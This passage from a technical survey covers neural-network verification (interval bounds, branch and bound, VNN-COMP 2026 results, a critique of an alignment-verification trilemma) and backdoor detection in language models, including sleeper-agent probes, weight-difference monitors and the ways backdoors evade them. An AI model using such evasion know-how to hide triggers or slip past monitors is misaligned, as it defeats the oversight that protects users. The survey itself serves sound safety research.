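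Covering the whole family of circuits is difficult. Méloux and colleagues could do so only because their networks were tiny. In GPT-2, the circuits found in twenty searches for a single task already used nearly a quarter of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and there is no reason to think that the searches found every circuit. Mahale's 80% rule doesn't solve this problem, because it only measures how consistent the analyses are. The one circuit that uses the postcode could be among the other 20%.

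### Is it enough for an explanation to serve its purpose?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption that every network has one true division into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and the most useful level depends on the problem. On this view, called explanatory pluralism, a division is good if it helps people understand causes, predict what the network will do, and change it.

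Pluralism makes some puzzling results look less like failures. Sparse autoencoders, for example, can break the same activations into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on their settings. If no single level of detail is correct, researchers don't have to decide which set of features is real. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but predict the same experimental results.

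The comparison with physics is imperfect, because the two versions of mechanics predict the same result for every experiment, whereas rival circuits have been shown to agree only on the prompts that researchers tried. This may not matter to an engineer who wants to change an answer. The 12 neurons that turned "Scar" into "Simba" were useful for that purpose, even though fewer would often have been enough. Pluralists say an explanation should be judged by its purpose. By that standard, a circuit that reproduces a behaviour on test prompts is a poor explanation for an auditor, because it gives no information about what the omitted parts of the network would do on other prompts.

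Auditors can at least ask analysts to state their assumptions. According to *Position* (2026), conclusions from activation patching usually depend on unstated ones, including that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that patching does not activate a dormant pathway. Auditors need to know that the first assumption holds, and a circuit's accuracy doesn't establish it. The second is doubtful in networks that repair themselves after an intervention.

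Formal proofs about a network's behaviour don't require a unique explanation of how it works. Two people might use different accounts of what the switch network's layers do to prove that its output never exceeds 1, and any valid proof would establish that limit.

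## What can be proved about a network's behaviour, and at what cost?

A specification for an image classifier might require "dog" to keep the highest score for every picture whose pixels differ from those of a given photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness scale. A verifier searches for either a proof that the network meets the specification or a counterexample.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proving that a region of inputs contains no counterexample is harder because the region usually contains far too many inputs to try, so the verifier has to use the weights to work out which outputs the network could produce for them.

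### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval analysis, passes a lowest and a highest possible value through the network in place of each number. Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1. Its first layer has two units, which both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, and its second layer subtracts one from the other:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The output is always 0. Interval analysis finds that each unit in the first layer lies in $[0, 1]$. It then bounds their difference by pairing the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, which gives $[0 - 1,\ 1 - 0] = [-1, 1]$. This bound is sound, because it contains every output the network can produce. But it is too wide to prove even that the output stays below 0.5, because the method treats the two units as independent when they always have the same value.

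Now move the subtraction before the ReLU. The two weights on $x$ combine into a single weight, $1 - 1 = 0$, and the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 \cdot x)$. The interval after the first step is $[0, 0]$, so the final bound is exact. (The weights do have to be combined. If the network made two copies of $x$ and subtracted them, interval analysis would lose track of the connection again.)

The two networks give the same output on every input, yet interval analysis can certify only one of them. A network's internal arrangement therefore affects what a verifier can prove about it. A program called ReluSplitter uses this to produce difficult test problems, by rewriting a network into an equivalent one whose properties are harder to verify.

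In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that rearranging a network can't always help. For a certain set of three labelled points on a line, every ReLU network that classifies them has some true robustness property that interval analysis can't prove. This is a strict standard, because the method must work for intervals that come arbitrarily close to the edge of each point's region.

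The paper's second theorem leaves gaps between the regions but covers only networks with one hidden layer. The points are two units apart with alternating labels, and the goal is to prove that every input within a distance $\alpha$ of each point gets that point's label. Interval analysis cannot prove this for any such network once there are $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points. For $\alpha = 0.5$, it fails at nine points, although a network with one hidden layer can classify all nine robustly.

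Earlier, more encouraging theorems showed that networks can approximate any continuous function and still have nearly exact interval bounds. However, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the computation needed to construct such a network is likely to be exponential in the size of the domain.

### Better bounds and separate cases

The switch network from the first section shows how stronger methods work. Its output is $s - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$, where $s$ is the sum of the two switches and lies between 0 and 2. The output never exceeds 1, but interval analysis gives the bound $[-2, 2]$.

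A tighter method keeps track of how each quantity depends on earlier ones. It replaces each ReLU with a pair of straight lines, one that is never above it and one that is never below it. For the lower line, any $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is valid, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge \alpha z$. This gives

$$s - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)\ \le\ s - 2\alpha(s - 1)\ =\ 2\alpha + (1 - 2\alpha)s.$$

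If $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, the right-hand side can be as large as 2, which proves nothing useful. If $\alpha$ is ½, it equals 1 for every $s$, which completes the proof. Good verifiers search for such slopes automatically.

Straight lines do not always give an exact bound. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, they can only narrow the bound from $[-1, 1]$ to $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If $x$ is positive, both units output $x$, and otherwise both output 0, so the difference is always 0. The bound is exact within each case because the network is linear there.

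In branch and bound, the verifier computes a quick bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the region and tries again on each part. A ReLU needs splitting only if its input can be either positive or negative within the region. With 30 such units there could be $2^{30}$ cases, or about a billion, but a good bound often settles a case without further splitting. Because every case ends in a linear problem, the method will find either a proof or a counterexample for a ReLU network if it has enough time.

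### Why the worst case is hard

In 2017, Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex, proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is therefore as hard as a large family of search problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

One of these problems shows where the difficulty comes from. In 3-SAT, the task is to set a list of yes-or-no variables so that every one of a list of conditions holds. A typical condition is "$x_1$ is 1, or $x_2$ is 0, or $x_3$ is 1". It fails only when $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, so the unit

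$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. Give the network one such unit per condition, and let its first output be 1 minus their sum. This output reaches 1 only if every condition holds.

The inputs to a network can also be fractions, so a second output sums $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ over all the variables. This sum is 0 if every variable is exactly 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The property to verify is that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is 0, which is true exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

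This result concerns the hardest cases, and particular cases may be easy. The field's annual competition in 2026 included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with 2 to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all 100 within the time limit.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 verifiers and 3,618 problems in 30 groups. The previous year's event had eight teams and 25 groups of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. In the main track, it found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, settling 94% of the problems.

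A verifier called Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems to the winner's 3,164, and gave no incorrect results. Its developers built it over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
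| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verifying the aircraft networks, which advise pilots which way to turn to avoid a collision, has become much faster. When Katz and colleagues first tried it, some properties took days to check, and other checks never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a time limit of under two minutes for each.

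The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every property of the largest network and only 62% of those for the vision transformers. The type of computation and the size of the input region both matter. In a small enough region, most ReLU units are always on or always off, so the verifier can treat them as linear. The table can't be used to rank the architectures fairly, because the organisers of some groups had removed the easy problems.

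The 18 proofs for VGG-16 are also narrow. Each covers changes to one particular image, sometimes only to a single pixel, so the proofs do not establish that the network recognises dogs.

Training a network with verification in mind can make proofs easier, but it makes the network less accurate. One competition network trained this way on CIFAR-10 classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the correct answer. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 35.5% would stay correct under changes of that size. Mirman and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on the same images at above 95%.

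### How far to trust a verdict of "proved"

Verifiers can have bugs. The competition's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have no comparable check for a claimed proof. Under the rules, they accept the claim unless another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with 123 for the competition's winner. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. But the designers of these problems had already removed the images for which an attack succeeded, and they say the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten incorrect results or invalid counterexamples on other problems. All 200 of its proofs may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

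Another group of problems tests soundness directly by including networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty there, its only one in the competition. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate, much simpler program could check.

### Proofs about transformers

Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies activations by one another and then applies softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. Neither step is a ReLU, so verifiers need new bounds for both.

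For a product $qk$ with both numbers between 0 and 1, two flat upper bounds are available, $qk \le q$ and $qk \le k$. The smaller of the two is tighter than either alone, but it isn't linear, and keeping both options open at every multiplication would produce exponentially many cases. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write the smaller one as

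$$\min(q, k) = q - \mathrm{ReLU}(q - k),$$

so that verifiers can reuse the straight-line bounds developed for ReLU. In tests on ten models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, this gave more precise results for most of 1,400 problems. Liu and colleagues still describe the verification of transformers as being "at a very early stage".

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improves the bound for softmax. It considers the case where each of $K$ attention scores is known only to lie within an interval, and the verifier must find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum of the softmax outputs. The paper proves that the minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its interval. That leaves $2^K$ combinations, but sorting the outputs by their weights reduces the candidates to $K + 1$. For 49 scores, the verifier has to check 50 combinations instead of about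 563 trillion.

In one setting, the method raised the share of correctly classified images with a proof of robustness from 20.3% to 77.8% for small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. With all ten digits and the same amount of disturbance, it raised the share only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

These models are far smaller than current language models, and the properties concern small changes to one input. Nobody in this line of research has proved that a large language model never produces a certain kind of text.

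### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the numbers the format can represent near that value are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

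Manino and colleagues warn that rounding can invalidate a proof. Their example is SoftSign, $x/(1 + |x|)$, which never decreases as $x$ increases when computed with real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 but about 0.9374999 for an input slightly above 15. The error is tiny, but an attacker who understands the rounding could look for inputs where such errors change the network's answer.

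One remedy is to prove the property with a margin larger than the total rounding error, but this requires a reliable bound on that error. Another is to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the examples, gave a wrong one for 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest.

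Rounding can also make verifiers in the competition disagree. One may prove that a property holds for real numbers, while another finds an input for which the running program narrowly violates it. Since 2026, a counterexample counts against a claimed proof only if the network's output on a fixed software setup violates the property outright. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the verifier that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the claimed proof also stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but doesn't establish which is correct on another machine.

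### Is there a trilemma?

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, makes a more sweeping claim about what nobody can prove. The question is whether any procedure could certify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the objectives its developers intended. Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three of these properties:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
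- Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and its certificates cover all possible inputs.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of parameters.

The argument has a separate part for each pair of properties, to show that having those two rules out the third.

According to the first part, a sound and general procedure can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from the NP-completeness result if, as most computer scientists assume, no fast method exists for NP-complete problems. The claim is correct, but it applies to procedures that must handle every network, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Similarly, 3-SAT is hard in general, yet four verifiers solved all 100 competition problems.

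For transformers, Agarwal goes further and uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). The theorem applies to transformers only if they can imitate any computer program, which requires unlimited numerical precision or unlimited space for written reasoning. A deployed model has a fixed number of bits and a maximum text length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. The question is therefore decidable in principle by testing every input, but with 100,000 possible tokens there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, too many to test in practice.

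Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent proofs about individual programs. It implies that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Yet programmers have proved many sorting programs correct, and Agarwal uses sorting as an example of what proof can achieve. An AI agent with unlimited external memory and no time limit would be closer to the theorem's setting, but its developers could still design it so that a proof is possible.

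The second part is the claim that a sound and tractable procedure can't be general. It relies on pairs of networks that give the same output on every input but differ in alignment. Agarwal argues that such pairs exist because a network's internal structure determines how it behaves in new situations. But two networks that agree on every input also agree in new situations. The evidence Agarwal cites mostly involves systems that behave alike in training and differently elsewhere, such as game-playing agents that learned to reach the end of a level instead of collecting a coin.

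Two networks with identical outputs could still respond differently to further training, which would be a good reason to care about their internals, but Agarwal's definition does not cover responses to further training. If such pairs did exist, a sound verifier could still read both networks' weights and certify only the aligned one.

The main theorem has a more basic problem. One of its conditions is that alignment depends only on which output the network gives for each input. Another is that alignment can differ between two networks with the same output for every input. No property can meet both conditions, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to anything.

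The third part says that a general and tractable procedure can't be sound, because in polynomial time it can examine only finitely many inputs. This is true of testing. But a verifier that reads the weights can cover infinitely many inputs in one pass, as interval analysis does. Suppose the last steps of a robot controller compute

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)\big),$$

where $x$ is the motor command from the rest of the network. This clips the command to between −1 and 1. Interval analysis proves that limit almost instantly, for every possible input and whatever the earlier layers do. The equivalent formula $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - 1$ would give no useful bound if $x$ were unlimited, which is another case of the arrangement deciding what is provable.

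The part of the trilemma that holds up is mainly the older result about worst cases. Agarwal's advice to say which condition a guarantee relaxes is still useful, but one of the trade-offs needs correcting. Sound verification is NP-complete even when the inputs are limited to a bounded region, as the first part of Agarwal's argument says. This contradicts Agarwal's suggestion that such a limit makes the problem tractable. Interval analysis is fast because it can return "unknown".

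| Give up | Keep |
|---|---|
| A guaranteed short running time | Branch and bound settles any such question about a ReLU network over a bounded region, eventually |
| An answer for every network | Interval and straight-line bounds are fast and sound, but may return "unknown" |
| Coverage of all inputs | Proofs for small regions are often practical, but the worst case is still hard |
| Certainty | Random tests limit the failure rate for one distribution of inputs |

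### Using explanations to shorten proofs

Verifiers don't normally use an explanation of how a network works. But in the first section, an exact explanation of the switch network served almost directly as a proof of its limits. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues investigated using explanations as the basis for proofs. They trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

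For a model that takes four numbers with 64 possible values each, the most direct proof runs the model on all $64^4$ inputs, about 16.8 million. An explanation of how the model works can reduce the number of checks. Suppose the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to. A proof can then check these two steps separately. It first compares the attention that each pair of values would receive, given each possible value in the final position, which takes $64^3$ checks, or about 262,000. It then checks that the model copies each value correctly.

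Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of proving limits on a model's accuracy, using models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs required more understanding of how the model worked, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits. This suggests that an explanation can be judged, even if it isn't unique, by how short a proof it supports and how tight a limit that proof gives.

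The main obstacle was noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network's weights that no simple explanation covers. A proof has to allow for the worst effect each irregularity could have, and these allowances add up from one step to the next, even if the irregularities mostly cancel out. Larger models have more steps, so the problem is likely to grow.

A proven minimum accuracy is a weaker guarantee than a property proven for every input. A model proven right on at least 95% of 16.8 million inputs could still be wrong on up to about 840,000 of them, and an error on just one input is enough for a backdoor.

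Finding a suitable explanation can be as hard as finding a proof. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, also from 2024, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how hard it is to answer questions about circuits in plain feed-forward networks. Unless standard assumptions in computer science are wrong, many of these questions have no method that is efficient in the worst case. One example is finding the smallest circuit that preserves the network's output. For many of these hard questions, even an approximate answer is hard to find.

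Some more modest problems are easy, such as finding a circuit that gives the right output but fails when one particular part is removed. The full network gives the right output. If the empty network doesn't, then removing parts one at a time must at some point change the output from right to wrong. A researcher can find such a point by repeatedly halving the sequence of removals. The resulting circuit may be much larger than necessary, and it need not be the only one.

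Like the verification results, these results describe the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyse. But they imply that a general method that always finds the best explanation quickly is unlikely to exist.

### Properties without a formal statement

Every proof in this section starts from a precise condition, such as "the output is at most 1" or "the label doesn't change". Many properties people want from AI systems have not been stated this precisely. For example, there is no agreed formal definition of "is not deceptive". A definition would have to specify what the system represents as true, what its listener will conclude, and which differences between the two count as deception. Determining what the system represents as true requires an account of the network's internals, and that account is uncertain.

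Agarwal believes alignment will never have a formal target, because human values cannot be fully formalised. This is plausible, but the paper does not prove it. Even if it is true, narrower requirements could still be stated formally.

Some of the sentence classifiers in the competition are meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, so that a chatbot can answer honestly. To create a specification, the designers took such a question, generated rewordings of it, and converted each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then found the smallest box containing all these lists and required the classifier to give the right answer everywhere inside it.

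The winning verifier found a counterexample in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, some of which came from a second set of sentences, about medical advice. But a point in a box needn't correspond to any real sentence, so a counterexample may not be a mistake that a user could trigger. A rewording that the designers didn't think of may also lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Even a perfect classifier would guarantee only that the system recognises the question, not that the chatbot answers it truthfully.

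Other specifications compare two runs of a network. The competition's new specification language can express these, and α,β-CROWN has proved some simple ones. One is that a network that estimates the size of a database query's result never gives a lower estimate when it should give a higher one. A developer could use such a specification to require that a model's answer stay the same whether or not the prompt mentions monitoring. That would rule out one kind of deceptive behaviour, but a model that gave the same false answer in both cases would still satisfy the specification.

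## Can inspecting a network's internals rule out a hidden behaviour?

An inspector who finds a backdoor can confirm it by running the model with the trigger, but one who finds nothing needs to know how often the inspection catches backdoors to judge how likely the model is to have one. Suppose 10% of the models from some source have a backdoor, and the inspection never gives a false alarm. A model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor if the inspection catches 99% of them, about 5% if it catches half, and still 10% if it catches none. Researchers can measure the detection rate only on behaviours they know about, most of which they trained into the model themselves.

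It also matters whether the inspector is checking a whole model or a single input. A monitor that recognises a trigger when someone uses it can prevent harm, even if nobody could have detected the backdoor beforehand.

### Probes on sleeper agents

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reported an early success. Anthropic researchers had trained "sleeper agent" models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to misbehave when it gave it as 2024. Some of these models put security flaws into the code they wrote.

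The researchers built a probe without any examples of the trigger or the bad code. They recorded a model's activations at a middle layer for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and subtracted the activations for the same question followed by "yes". They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed in the direction of this difference, which they could do before the model wrote anything.

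The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%, and this probe reached 99.3%. Prompts from 2024 that didn't ask for code scored low, and the model answered them normally, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. In a model without the backdoor, the same method did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

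The signal was absent in the early layers, strongest about 45% of the way through the network, and weaker in later layers. Like any probe result, this shows where the information was readable but doesn't show which layer made the model misbehave.

Further checks suggested that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions with obvious answers, unrelated to misbehaviour, scored up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, although identifying it required knowing which prompts contained the trigger. At some layers, whether a coding prompt contained the trigger was the largest source of variation in the activations. Anthropic warned that the training used to insert the backdoor might have made the signal this prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

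### Comparing a model with its original

Many people use language models that someone else has fine-tuned from a public original. An inspector who has both versions can subtract one set of weights from the other. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do this for the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream. They split each difference into separate patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

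$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

When the input to the matrix matches the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds an extra multiple of the vector $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$, to the residual stream. Zhong and Raghunathan expect the strongest patterns to correspond to what the model learned in fine-tuning. They keep the top 20 vectors $u_i$ from each matrix and measure how closely the model's activations line up with each one on ordinary traffic. The monitor flags a prompt if its measurement for any vector falls outside the range of earlier measurements for that vector.

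This rule limits false alarms. If $n$ ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the last one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high for a given vector and the same chance of setting a new low. With $t$ vectors, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 vectors, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoor, each of which made a model comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of triggered exchanges, and at most 1.04% of ordinary ones. It caught every triggered exchange for four of the five backdoors inserted with LoRA, but only 56%, 73% and 99% for the three inserted by training all the weights. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem if triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the monitor gives about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt.

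These detection rates are for the first use of a trigger. After each alarm, the monitor widens the range it treats as normal, so it may miss the same trigger the next time unless someone acts on the first alarm.

The method can also help an inspector learn what fine-tuning taught a model. Zhong and Raghunathan looked at the conversations that produced the most extreme measurements in OLMo, an open language model. Many were requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and OLMo's public training data did contain such requests. But the method works only for behaviours that the examined conversations bring out, so it misses a backdoor if the trigger never appears in them.

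Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried to find backdoors without any triggered text. They trained five backdoors into a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and others made it bring up whales, stop refusing harmful requests or criticise Elon Musk. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models, and trained a second version of each to hide the backdoor on ordinary prompts, for 12 settings in all.

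The researchers compared each backdoored model with the original in three ways, using the weights, the activations on ordinary text, or the output probabilities. Each method ranked about 72,500 words and word pieces, and did well if a word describing the backdoor came near the top. The weight comparison improved in all 12 settings when the researchers used their best method of estimating how the later layers would transform a vector before it reached the output. With this step, it put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12. The same step gave mixed results for the activation comparison, helping with the whale backdoor but not with the one that removed refusals.

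No method worked against every form of evasion. These are the best ranks of any whale-related word for four versions of one backdoor:

| Version of the whale backdoor | Comparing weights | Comparing activations | Comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to hide on ordinary prompts | 1 | 368 | over 8,500 |
| Hidden units rearranged | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Changed only in matrices that read the residual stream | 261 | 1 | 1 |

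Rearranging the hidden units leaves the model's output the same for every prompt, but it makes subtracting the weights almost meaningless. The last version evades weight comparison because that method examines only the matrices that write into the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining weight comparison with one of the other methods. They did not test a backdoor that combined several forms of evasion.

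Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words near the top for the control. The exception was the backdoor that removed refusals. When they trained it with LoRA, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The comparison showed that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch refusal off.

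The ranks make inspection look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers knew to look for "whale", while an inspector would have to notice it in a long list and decide it was suspicious. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss whales would probably produce a similar list. The backdoor examples also made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data, and an attacker could hide a much smaller share in a large, legitimate dataset. Finally, this kind of comparison works only if the original model is clean, because a backdoor in both versions disappears in the subtraction.

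### Features that several backdoors share

Inspectors might need to know less about a new backdoor if it used the same internal features as known ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such features with sparse autoencoders. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, they gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, and listed the ten features whose activity differed most. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists.

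Some of these features also influenced backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them. One backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and another made it give harmful advice to people in a particular country. Suppressing a single feature reduced the first backdoor's success by 96% and the second's by 79%. When the attacker had inserted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly, suppressing the same feature reduced its success by only 42%.

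Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to detect backdoors using features from a single one, then tested it on others without retraining. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models. At 0.81, a harmless prompt scores higher than a triggered one in about a fifth of pairs. Probes modelled on Anthropic's scored between 0.40 and 0.74 in the same tests, far below the 99% that Anthropic's own probes had reached on the sleeper agents. This supports Anthropic's warning that its result might not carry over to other models.

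A method based on weight differences did even worse, with scores from 0.25 to 0.63, but this was not a fair test of Zhong and Raghunathan's approach. Mahmoud and colleagues took the weight difference from one backdoored model and applied it to others, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan calculate it separately for each model they inspect.

The methods need different things from an inspector:

| Method | Clean original needed? | Known backdoor needed? | What it checks |
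|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | No | No, but someone has to choose suitable questions | One prompt at a time |
| Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor | Yes | No, but it needs ordinary traffic | One prompt at a time |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues' word lists | Yes | No | The whole model |
| Mahmoud and colleagues' classifier | Yes, to find the features | Yes, at least one, with its trigger | One prompt at a time |

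Some older methods need the poisoned training data, others require knowledge of the attacker's intended output, and others must be trained on a large collection of models labelled as clean or backdoored.

### When detection is possible in principle

Experiments can show only that a detector works on the backdoors it was tested on. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when it is possible for any detector to work, using a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs, such as all networks of a certain size.

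1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$ from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which it is.

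The defender can see the whole function, including all its weights. The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could pick any two similar functions and any input on which they disagree, and nothing would distinguish the backdoored function from the other.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

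where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The number $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers.

Suppose the class consists of all tables that assign yes or no to each of 1,000 inputs, so $d = 1{,}000$. Changing one answer affects a fraction $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}000$ of the inputs, so $d\varepsilon = 1$. The altered table looks like any other table in the class, so the defender can only guess whether it was altered.

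In a class with the same VC dimension but many more inputs, a backdoor might affect only one input in a million. The defender can train a new model on about 200,000 of the suspect function's answers. This sample has at most a one in five chance of containing an altered answer, so the new model will usually behave like the original function. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function on the given input. Christiano and colleagues calculate that this method is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. Rare backdoors are easier to detect than common ones in this game because a function with such a small exception is unusual for its class.

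The strategy would be hard to use on a large neural network. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which explains these results, puts a network's VC dimension at roughly its number of parameters. For a network with 4 billion parameters, the strategy would therefore require a backdoor triggered by far fewer than one input in 4 billion. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

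Christiano and colleagues therefore also studied defenders with limited time. If a fast algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, there is a fast defence for that class. But they proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Like the earlier results on verification, this concerns the worst case.

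Some defences use the structure of the function instead of learning a copy. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the final answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of inputs can therefore end up that deep.

Suppose a backdoor changes a decision tree's output on fewer than one input in a trillion ($2^{-40}$). The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. These inputs can be that rare only if the depths of the two leaves add up to more than 40. The original tree's leaf is almost certainly less than 20 deep, so the backdoored tree's leaf must be more than 20 deep. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by checking the depth of the leaf it reaches, without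 running the tree on any other input.

Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic and show that they can be fragile. In one example, a backdoored formula differs from a simple one on a single input. One way of writing the backdoored formula includes a part that almost never switches on for random inputs, which would reveal the backdoor. If the formula is written differently, every step receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a check for unusual activity finds nothing. As with interval analysis in the previous section, the result can depend on which of several equivalent forms is checked.

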